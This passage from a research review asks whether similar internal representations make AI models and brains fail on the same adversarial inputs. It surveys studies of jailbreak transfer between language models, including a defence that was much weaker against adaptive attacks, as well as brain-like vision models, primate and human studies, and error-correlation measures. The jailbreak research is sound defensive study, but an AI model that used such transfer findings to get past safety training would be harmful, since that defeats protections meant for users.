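They tested the defence on five models with 2,000 attacks, most of them built on other models. People then checked the automated verdicts, both with and without the defence. The attack success rate on Mistral fell from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models started between 1% and 3% and ended at 1% or below, so most of the evidence comes from Mistral. On a second set of harmful requests, the success rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% on Qwen.

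Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Mistral several times, changing one training goal at a time, to find out which goals mattered. The last column of the table gives the increase in refusals of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

| Version of the training | CKA with anchor, harmful prompts | CKA with anchor, attacked prompts | Transfer | Extra refusals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
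| Full defence | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.1% | 4 |
| No repulsion | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0% | 32 |
| Strong repulsion | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.5% | 49 |
| No direct refusal training | 0.67 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 5 |

Transfer fell to zero even without repulsion, so repulsion wasn't necessary to stop these attacks. Its main benefit was that the model refused fewer harmless prompts. The version without direct refusal training had the highest transfer rate in these tests. It was also the least similar to the anchor on attacked prompts, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. It was the most similar on harmful prompts without an attack, which fits the hypothesis, but other versions with scores above 0.6 on those prompts had no transfer.

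In early experiments, repulsion alone brought attack success close to zero, but at that strength it also damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts. A model that produces garbled text can't give a useful harmful answer either. Three older defences that don't use an anchor also brought transfer to Mistral down to 2% or less, though they caused more garbled text or unnecessary refusals. Even using a model's own original version as the anchor gave some protection. These results suggest that retraining how a model handles harmful prompts can stop this kind of transfer, whether or not the model ends up less like other models.

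AnchorRep was much less effective when the attacker had access to the defended model and built new attacks on it. It reduced the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack, but often only slightly. One text-based method worked on Mistral 58% of the time with or without the defence. Attacks on internal activity still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that such attacks rarely transfer between independently developed models.

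Models that process both images and text provide clearer evidence that vulnerability can change while representations stay similar. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) tested whether training these models to stop giving harmful answers to text also protects them against harmful images. It compared each model's representations of those images before and after the training. In five of six cases, a larger change in the representations went with better protection. In the sixth, a version of LLaVA, the success rate of image attacks fell from 86% to 1%, although the CKA score between the old and new representations was 0.95. The paper attributes this to a change in the boundary between answering and refusing. If that is correct, the model before and after training is a real example of two systems with similar representations and different readouts.

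### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies by Angell and colleagues and Wertheizer and colleagues differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Angell and colleagues | Wertheizer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the correlation | 20, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters | 13, from 6 to 11 billion parameters |
| Similarity score | Mutual nearest-neighbor | CKA, RSA and two others |
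| Prompts for similarity | Harmless | Harmful |
| Depth of the layer | 80% | 50% |
| Attacks | 33 kinds, the same prompts for every model | One method, with new attacks for each source |
| Responses per attack | 10 | 1 |
| Measure of transfer | AUROC | Success rate |

The measure of transfer probably matters most. The reversal between families seems to arise because some targets fail more easily than others, which the AUROC largely ignores. Suppose attacks from one source work on 70% of prompts for one target and 5% for another. The AUROC can still be 0.8 for both, as long as the prompts that work tend to be those that were strong against the source. So similarity could predict which prompts will break a target, as Angell and colleagues found, even if it doesn't predict how many will.

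The number of responses per prompt matters too. Angell and colleagues found that for nearly one prompt in five, the grades of a model's ten responses ranged from 0 to 1. A single response can easily miss a weakness, so the success rates in the other study are noisier.

The two sets of results are compatible, but neither study makes up for what the other lacks. Angell and colleagues would need to report the relationship separately for pairs within and between families. Wertheizer and colleagues would need a measure that accounts for how fragile each target is. If their data showed a reversal even with the AUROC, the studies would conflict.

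*JailBound* (2026) also found that transfer rates varied widely between targets and cautions that its results do not show that family similarity was the cause.

### The same training, different jailbreaks

In a more controlled experiment, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 billion-parameter models whose training history is fully known (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). They started with 75 base models, three trained from scratch on each of 25 collections of text. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

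For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they sampled 20 responses from every model and calculated how often the model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 responses. The correlation measures shared failure directly, without a similarity score.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
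| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate base models | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models built on the same base failed on nearly the same prompts. Training a new base model on the same text lowered the correlation between models' failures much more than changing the text did. Even repeated training runs with the same text, text order and starting weights produced models whose failures correlated at only 0.84 with the original model's and with each other's. Tiny differences in how the hardware carries out calculations apparently changed the course of training.

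By contrast, shared training images made a large difference to transfer in Szegedy and colleagues' early experiments on digit classifiers. The language models' training collections may have overlapped, since they differ partly in how people filtered the text, and overlap would make the effect of changing the text look smaller. The choice of text still explained about half of the variation in models' average vulnerability, so training data can make two models equally fragile without giving them the same weak points.

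The correlation is still high, at 0.779, between models that share neither their text nor their base model. Chang and colleagues explain that nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, so any two will agree to some extent. For the same reason, the AUROC can be well above 0.5 for two models that have nothing in common except that the same prompts are easy or hard for both. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each request and each jailbreak on a subset of the prompts, the gap between models with the same base and models that shared only their text grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

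These differences barely show up in success rates. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts succeeded 99% as often as on the first model when the models had the same base, 93% as often when they shared only the training text, and 92% as often when they shared neither. This may partly explain why attacks from unrelated models worked almost as well on Mistral-family models as attacks from related ones. The differences are larger for someone choosing which attack to test first. The jailbreak that worked best on one model was also the best on another 67% of the time if they had the same base, but only 27% if they shared just the training text.

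A developer usually knows which base model a product uses, and in this experiment that was enough to separate the pairs with nearly identical failures from the rest. To be useful, a similarity score would have to improve predictions for models with different bases, where there was less variation to predict. For the main collection of text, the three pairs of original base models had average correlations between 0.79 and 0.83. These models were small and shared an architecture and the same safety training, so commercial models from different companies could vary more. Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models and the verdicts on each prompt, so other researchers could check whether RSA scores identify the pairs with the most similar failures among models with different bases.

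## Brains and models: similar representations, similar weaknesses?

Every artificial network compared so far fails under some attack, so the question was whether two networks fail on the same inputs. Most people, by contrast, still see a cat in an adversarial photograph of a cat. If similar representations make systems fail on the same inputs, they should also make them succeed on the same inputs, so a network with a sufficiently brain-like representation should resist the attacks that people resist. Several teams have tested whether more brain-like models are harder to fool. Others have tested shared failure more directly, by measuring whether images that fool models have any effect on people and monkeys.

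### Networks built to resemble the visual system

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first found that convolutional networks with a layer that better matched recordings from primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks. To test whether copying V1 would make a network more robust, they built VOneNets, which put a fixed simulation of V1 in front of an ordinary trainable network.

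*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the three parts of the simulation. The first is a bank of filters that each respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width. Their properties are drawn at random from distributions that neuroscientists have measured in V1 neurons. In the second part, half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe in an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The third part adds random noise that resembles the variability of real neurons.

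VOneNets resisted both attacks and ordinary image corruptions better than the same networks without the front end, and were about as accurate on clean photographs. Dapello and colleagues found that all the parts of the simulation contributed to the improved resistance.

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tests whether a network needs to match V1 closely or just benefits from having stripe detectors. The researchers kept the V1-like front end but drew the filter properties uniformly instead of from the biological distributions. Robustness fell by 8.72% in relative terms, so a close match did help somewhat. However, this figure is for image corruptions, not attacks, and robustness to one doesn't always come with robustness to the other. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing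 the filters for fine detail makes such a network more vulnerable to attacks but less vulnerable to blur.

In a second project, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, 2022) trained networks both to recognise objects and to have a higher CKA score with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. This is the late visual region in the 2008 comparison of monkeys and people. The networks became more robust to attacks, and their behaviour became more like people's.

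Like Wiedeman and Wang's experiment with digit classifiers, this approach tests for a causal link by changing the similarity directly, but the training may have changed more than the similarity score. Neither project shows that the attacks that still fooled these networks would also fool a primate.

### A survey of 118 models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the same relationship in models built by others and collected in Brain-Score, a public library that scores image models on 106 benchmarks. The neural benchmarks compare a model with recordings from visual cortex, the behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and the engineering ones measure its performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

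They attacked 118 models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and recorded how often each model still gave the right answer. They kept the perturbations very small, at most 1/255, because larger ones would have reduced most models' accuracy to nearly zero and left no differences to explain. They then compared each model's robustness with its average score on each kind of benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Budgets with a significant correlation | Most variation in robustness explained |
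|---|---|---|
| Neural | All three | 13% |
| Behavioural | Only the smallest | 7.1% |
| Engineering | The two smallest | 27% |

A model's average brain-similarity score is therefore a weak guide to its robustness, explaining 13% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.36). The engineering benchmarks predicted robustness best, although they don't compare models with brains.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. The strong neural predictors measured how well a model accounts for the responses of V1 and of V2, the next visual area, to pictures of natural textures. The strong engineering predictors were tests that give an object the wrong texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, and measure how often the model classifies the object by its shape. Behavioural benchmarks often correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets, so models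 that behaved more like people could be easier to fool.

With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, there are 318 correlations, and the highest will partly reflect luck. The leading benchmarks measure related things, which is reassuring, but a common cause could explain that too. If adversarial training makes models rely more on shape, for example, a few adversarially trained models in the sample would raise the correlation between shape reliance and robustness. The two neural benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues single out use a fitted regression, not RSA, so their success doesn't show that an RSA score would predict robustness.

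The survey also casts some doubt on the earlier work with VOneNets. Hoak and colleagues left out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suspect that the V1 simulation disrupts the gradients that most attacks follow, which would make a network look more robust than it is. This is a well-known problem with defences that add noise, but the failed runs don't show that VOneNets are fragile. One of AutoAttack's four attacks needs only a model's outputs, so running it alone on the VOneNets would be a useful check.

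### Robust models that categorise differently from people

If robustness and human-like vision were closely linked, robust models should classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They used controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models give different classifications.

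To make each picture, the researchers gave two classifiers different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched for a picture that the first would confidently classify as a lion and the second as a race car. The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the pictures all contained something object-like. Sixty people then chose between the two target classes for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each one.

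On the pictures designed to target it, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. By comparison, a person's choice matched the majority of the other viewers at least 85% of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers targeted by each picture always give opposite answers and a person's choice must match exactly one of them. A single classifier could still have agreed with people well over half the time, but none did. Even when all ten viewers agreed, each classifier was right only about half the time.

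A fairer comparison uses classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. On average, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, so on these pictures a robust classifier differed from other robust classifiers about as much as it differed from a person. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to make robust classifiers disagree, though, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs.

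Among the 17 models, the more robust ones did not agree more with people. But all 17 rank near the top of a public robustness leaderboard, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained models were no more similar to two regions of macaque visual cortex than ordinary models were.

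Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps a model's answers stable only in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph. It doesn't determine where the boundary between lions and race cars should lie elsewhere, so a model can be robust without categorising as people do. The converse could still hold, because a model that categorised every image as people do would resist any attack that people resist.

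### Brain scans of people viewing adversarial images

Two teams have used RSA to study how the brain responds to adversarial images. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, made two altered versions of each of 40 photographs. In the first, faint interference left the object recognisable to people but made the network AlexNet over 99% confident of a wrong answer. The second looked like noise to people, but AlexNet was about 99% confident that it showed the original object.

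Three people, one of them an author of the paper, viewed all 120 images in an fMRI scanner. For each of five visual regions, Zhang and colleagues made one RDM for the original photographs and one for each altered set, then correlated the originals' RDM with the other two. In every region of every person, the correlation was higher for the interference images' RDM, so the brain's geometry agreed with what people saw.

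In its first six layers, AlexNet's geometry looked more like human perception than like its own classifications. The interference images also had the higher correlation with the originals in these layers, although AlexNet misclassified every one of them. There was no significant difference in the seventh layer, and the noise images had the higher correlation only in the output layer.

The contrast between brain and network is less striking than it seems. The interference images have nearly the same pixels as the originals, so almost any visual system would give the two sets similar geometry, and in people this similarity happens to match what they perceive. Comparing two RDMs also doesn't show that an altered dog image evokes the same response as the original. If interference shifted all 40 responses by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would stay the same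 even if every response crossed into another class.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted AlexNet's features to each person's brain responses to the original photographs, then used the fit to predict responses to the altered ones. Of the 120 fitted models, 113 predicted responses to the interference images better than chance, but only nine did so for the noise images. AlexNet's features still matched the brain to some extent on the interference images, which AlexNet got wrong and people got right, so predicting shared failures from this match would have been wrong for those images.

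In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people as they viewed 48 pictures in four versions: clean, altered by each of two attacks on the network VGG19, and covered in random noise. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants judged whether it belonged to the same category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. They were right 97.5% of the time for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. The differences were not significant.

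This was an easy test for people to pass. Both attacks were meant to make VGG19 classify the pictures as gibbons, and half of the pictures already showed human or animal faces. Someone who mistook a face for a gibbon would still have correctly answered "animate".

The brain data are harder to interpret. The brain's RDMs for attacked pictures correlated with the network's RDMs for clean pictures, but the brain's RDMs for clean pictures did not. Han and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex registers adversarial changes and that a later stage corrects for them. But people's RDMs for clean pictures also had small negative correlations with their own RDMs for altered versions of the same pictures. That is hard to explain unless the recordings were very noisy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, so these results are weak evidence.

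### Small effects on people's choices

An attack may influence people without making them misname what they see. To detect such an influence, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* used a harder task. Its 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed in the same place by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and chose which of two things the picture showed, such as a cat or a dog.

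The researchers built the attacks on ten networks at once and first blurred the networks' input as the eye does, so that the attacks could use only information available to people. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is visible but doesn't change what the picture shows. As a control, they flipped the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time.

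People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of between 4 and 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same design and number of people. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's target more than half the time in this condition, so the attack did more than make the pictures harder to see.

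The 2018 team concluded that their attacks do not fool people who have unlimited time to look. They suggested that people might be more robust than the networks when the brain has time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lack, or that people might be just as fragile, but to different attacks that nobody can find by attacking a network. Human vision would be a good model for a defence only if the first explanation were right, but in either case people don't share the networks' failures.

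Veerabadran and colleagues then measured much weaker influences, with no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People couldn't answer by identifying the object, since it was the same in both. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each with almost 400 people, and limited the changes to between 2 and 16 steps out of 255.

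| The two pictures | Choices that matched the attack, beyond 50% |
|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 percentage points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with the alteration flipped | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards a third class | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and "cat" stands for any of several target classes. In the last version, people chose in the attack's direction 52% of the time when the change was only 2 steps. A network not used to build the attack did so 85.3% of the time. The influence on people is real, since it appeared for every class, but it is much smaller than the influence on the network.

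People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to identify altered pictures one at a time, even with changes of 16 steps. The experiments therefore show a shared sensitivity rather than a shared failure, since the same faint pattern pushes people and networks in the same direction but changes only the networks' answers. Pictures that affected a network more also tended to affect people more, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

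Brain-like design doesn't seem to explain the shared sensitivity. The layout of convolutional networks is based on the visual system, unlike that of transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other. Images altered using either kind of network biased people's choices. When people compared the altered images directly, they found the transformer's more convincing, perhaps because the changes tended to follow the edges of objects. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer.

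Other experiments have used images that look obviously strange to people, such as patterns resembling television static that a network confidently labels. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often tell which label a machine will give such an image, though predicting a machine's label is different from making the same mistake. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the significance of this result. It reports that agreement with the networks was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and possible answers. The remaining agreement looked like educated guessing based on colour and other superficial features.

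### Attacks on monkeys and people through a model of neurons

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used several methods to alter photographs of human faces to look like monkey faces, and the reverse. They showed the altered images to two monkeys while recording neurons that respond to faces, and asked people to sort the same images, with up to four seconds to answer. They then trained a classifier on the neurons' responses to unaltered faces and checked whether it assigned the altered faces to the wrong species.

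Attacks built on 14 networks had almost no effect on the monkeys' neurons or people's answers, even when the changes were easy to see. Yuan and colleagues measured each alteration by its mean squared error, the average of the squared changes in pixel values. An error of 2.1 was enough to make the networks classify a human face as a monkey half the time, but it took an error of 750 to make people do so, even with the most effective method. For monkey faces classified as human, the figures were 4.3 for the networks and 550 for people.

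Yuan and colleagues describe the gap as more than a hundredfold, but squaring exaggerates it. The typical change to a pixel was about 19 times larger in the first case and 11 times larger in the second. They also point out that they could optimise an attack directly on the networks but not on people.

The best method tested for making people see a monkey used a network fitted to the recorded responses of 22 monkey face neurons. At the highest level of image change, it worked 64% of the time. A model of monkey neurons therefore helped to fool people, which would make sense if the two species share many weaknesses. Consistent with this, images that shifted the monkeys' neurons more also tended to fool more people, and the correlation was as high as the consistency between individuals allowed. In five of six comparisons, the networks' pattern of success across images matched the monkey and human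 patterns less well than those two patterns matched each other.

This is the best evidence in these studies that similar systems fail in similar ways. The 2008 study had already found a substantial correlation between the RDMs of monkeys and people. But monkeys and people share far more than representational geometry, including similar eyes, and this is only one pair of species. The result can't show that the geometry is responsible for the shared failures, or that an RSA score would predict which networks fail as people do.

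Yuan and colleagues also found that networks were poor at predicting neurons' responses to the altered faces when fitted to responses to other categories of image. Zhang and colleagues had more success with their interference images, but those were almost identical to the photographs used for fitting. The altered faces were much less like the images used to fit Yuan's networks, and those networks did about as poorly when fitted to one category of clean image and tested on another.

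### Fragile neurons, steady perception

An attack on a network uses the network's gradients. Nobody can calculate the gradients of a brain, so attacks on people were developed on networks and had to transfer to people. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to a direct attack by repeatedly improving a model of the neurons they attacked.

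Researchers recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex and fitted a network to predict each site's response. Each day for six days, they used the network to design small changes to photographs that should strongly affect a particular site. They showed the monkey the altered photographs, then retrained the network on the results. For the smallest changes, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

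The measure of fragility for site i is the largest change in its response that an attacker can cause:

sᵢ(ε) = average over images x of max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here rᵢ(x) is the site's response to image x, and δ is the alteration. To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the result by how much the response normally varies between photographs. The size of the alteration, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. In a standard 224 by 224 image, an alteration of size 1 typically changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step out of 255. People asked to detect alterations that small were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

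Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than the monkey's neurons, as expected. But the equivalent units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true gap between these two networks and the neurons is probably larger, because Guo and colleagues had full knowledge of the networks they attacked but relied on an imperfect model to attack the neurons.

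Small changes to a picture had large effects on single sites. One site responded strongly to its preferred category and weakly to dogs, but a barely visible change to the dog pictures made it respond to them just as strongly. On average, a change of size 4, or about 2.6 steps per colour value, was enough to do this. At size 10, the sites fired more for altered pictures from a category they normally responded to weakly (about 310 spikes per second) than for clean pictures from their preferred category (216). The altered pictures didn't usually look like the preferred category.

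An earlier step in the study supports the use of similarity scores. Before the experiment, Guo and colleagues had to choose a network and layer to start from. They ranked the candidates by CKA with the neurons' responses, by how well a fitted regression predicted those responses, and by how strongly attacks on each layer affected the neurons without any fitting. All three methods picked the same layer of the same moderately robust ResNet-50. CKA thus found a good source model without running attacks, as Cox and Bunzel hope it can. Agreement on the best candidate doesn't show that CKA ranked the others correctly, though, and Guo and colleagues found that testing the attacks directly separated the candidates more clearly.

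They call their main result an apparent paradox, because the primate visual system seems robust but its neurons are not. They offer two explanations. Primate vision may not be robust, and nobody has noticed because nobody has attacked a person's judgments as persistently as they attacked these neurons. Alternatively, the brain may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons or by processing them further at a later stage.

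Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that it is not a paradox for a monkey's neurons to be fragile while its perception is steady. This would be surprising only if a few neurons were enough to determine what the monkey sees. If many neurons contribute, a system can be robust even though each of its neurons is fragile.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose the brain identifies an object from the average response of N neurons, and the worst alteration of size ε for any one neuron changes that neuron's response by gε. If two neurons' worst alterations have a cosine of c with each other, the worst alteration for the average changes it by

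gε √[1/N + (1 − 1/N)c].

If the neurons have nothing in common (c = 0), the average of 100 neurons is a tenth as sensitive as a single neuron. An attack aimed at just one of them, like those in the experiment, changes the average by a hundredth as much as it changes that neuron. A real change from dog to cat can still move the average fully if it moves all the neurons in the same direction. The protection depends on the neurons having different weaknesses, so if c is 0.1, even a million neurons can't bring the sensitivity of the average below about 32% of a single neuron's.

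Robust neurons don't guarantee a robust system. Suppose a system's answer depends on a score equal to 100 times the difference between two neurons' responses. An attack that raises one response by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01 barely changes either response, but it changes the score by 2.

The monkey only had to look at the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether they fooled it. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume they didn't, which is plausible for changes that people could hardly detect, but Guo and colleagues' first explanation is still possible. The failure of attacks built on networks doesn't rule it out, since transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones.

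The main difficulty for the argument from similarity is that the same neurons, and so the same RSA score, could go with either steady or fragile perception, depending on how later stages combine their signals. Comparing the fragility of individual neurons and units doesn't resolve this, because the adversarially trained networks matched or beat the monkey on that measure, and similar networks still disagreed with people about lions and race cars. Lonnqvist and colleagues add that recordings from a small number of neurons may miss much of what the whole population encodes. They recommend recording from many more neurons and giving more weight to whether models behave as people do.

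## Tests that measure shared failure directly

The recordings from the monkey's neurons could not show whether its perception was fragile. Researchers can also compare two systems' failures directly, or search for inputs that the systems treat differently. These tests come closer to what a developer wants to know, but unlike a table of distances, they require material such as questions with known answers or existing attacks.

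### Agreement about mistakes

Error consistency measures how often two systems are right or wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracy predicts. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people rate the same cases alike. Let c_obs be the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and c_exp the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

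κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the systems are always right and wrong together.

Suppose system A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, system B answers 70, and both are wrong on 15. Both are then right on 65, so c_obs is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which makes κ = 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. Independent errors would have produced six joint failures instead of 15. If B failed on every question that A failed on, κ would still be only 0.74, because B makes ten more mistakes than A. A gap in accuracy therefore limits how high κ can go.

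Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people did about which pictures were hard. On the pictures with mismatched textures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S has feedback connections and a high score on Brain-Score, the library of brain comparisons, and its designers called it the best current model of this part of primate vision. Yet its mistakes were no more human-like than ResNet-50's. Its κ was also 0.07 with people, compared with 0.71 with ResNet-50.

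Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Goel and colleagues therefore devised a variant, CAPA, that counts only identical answers as agreement and can use the probabilities models assign to each option. If the questions in the example have four options and the systems give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 15 joint failures, CAPA is 0.45. If all 15 pairs of wrong answers differ, CAPA falls to 0.17, while error consistency stays at 0.47.

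### Hard questions or shared weaknesses?

Two models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each half. Both models are 70% accurate overall, and their error consistency is 0.30, even though the only weakness they share is finding the same half hard.

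Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, each differing from the original in one respect, such as the architecture, the learning rate or the order of the data. Error consistency with the original was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made no more difference than random variation in how the hardware carries out calculations. In a comparison of 13 of these networks, all were right on the same 48% of the test images and wrong on the same 14%.

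When Meding and colleagues removed the "trivial" and "impossible" images, error consistency fell sharply, often to nearly zero. The same happened with 11 much more varied networks, including a transformer and an adversarially trained one. They conclude that the mix of image difficulties hid real differences between models.

That seems right, but removing the images on which all models agree is bound to lower agreement somewhat. With only two models, only disagreements would remain. And an image that every network gets wrong may be impossible to classify, or it may expose a flaw that all the networks have. People shown one trivial and one impossible image could tell which was which 81% of the time, so some of what makes an image hard for networks also makes it look hard to people, but the networks may still have flaws that people don't.

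### Correlated errors among language models

The same problem appears in recent work on language models. Kim and colleagues studied 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models when they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy alone didn't explain this.

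Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined both sets of results. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The new analysis allows for difficulty by assuming that model j answers item i correctly with probability

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. They then correlated whatever this formula left unexplained. The correlations between models shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

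Language models may still have many weaknesses in common despite this result, because the formula has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlations looked like noise, although these models presumably have a lot in common. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other companies. A question that exposes a flaw in every model in the sample looks hard until a model without the flaw is added and gets it right. Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can make the models look independent. They don't think the leaderboard data can settle whether shared weaknesses or question difficulty explains the correlations.

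Whether to control for question difficulty depends on the purpose. A company that uses one model to check another should look at the raw rate of joint failure, whether the failures come from hard questions or a shared flaw. A study of which pairs of models are unusually alike has to control for difficulty, as Chang and colleagues did in their analysis of jailbreaks.

A high correlation between errors can also come partly from how error is defined. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known by then. It defined each model's error as its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models. Subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts raises the correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters who each picked a probability at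 random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The models surely forecast better than that, but the correlation by itself is weak evidence that they share weaknesses. According to the paper, some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from text that contains no errors to observe. They collected repeated responses from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much it helps to compress two models' responses together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between x and y is

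[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

For instance, if two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is 50/120, or 0.42. Texts that share more patterns compress to a shorter joint version, so the distance between them is smaller. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of every response and subtracted the part of the distance predictable from the shuffled versions, so the measure reflects the order of the text and not just which characters it contains.

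They then tested the models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance and for how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that were further apart in the compression test shared fewer errors. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted shared errors.

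The consistency is encouraging, but a correlation of −0.22 leaves about 95% of the variation in ranks unexplained. The result also depends somewhat on the controls, since the correlation was −0.15 without the one for meaning. Still, this method forecasts shared failure without using internal activity or known mistakes, so it can cover closed commercial models, which RSA can't.

### Comparing decisions instead of answers

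Error consistency provides little information when two systems rarely make mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* gets more information from each image by measuring how strongly the image pushes a system towards one category. For two categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers find the weighted sum of a system's unit responses that best separates them. The value of this sum for an image is its decision variable, which is far to one side for an obvious car and near the middle for an ambiguous one.

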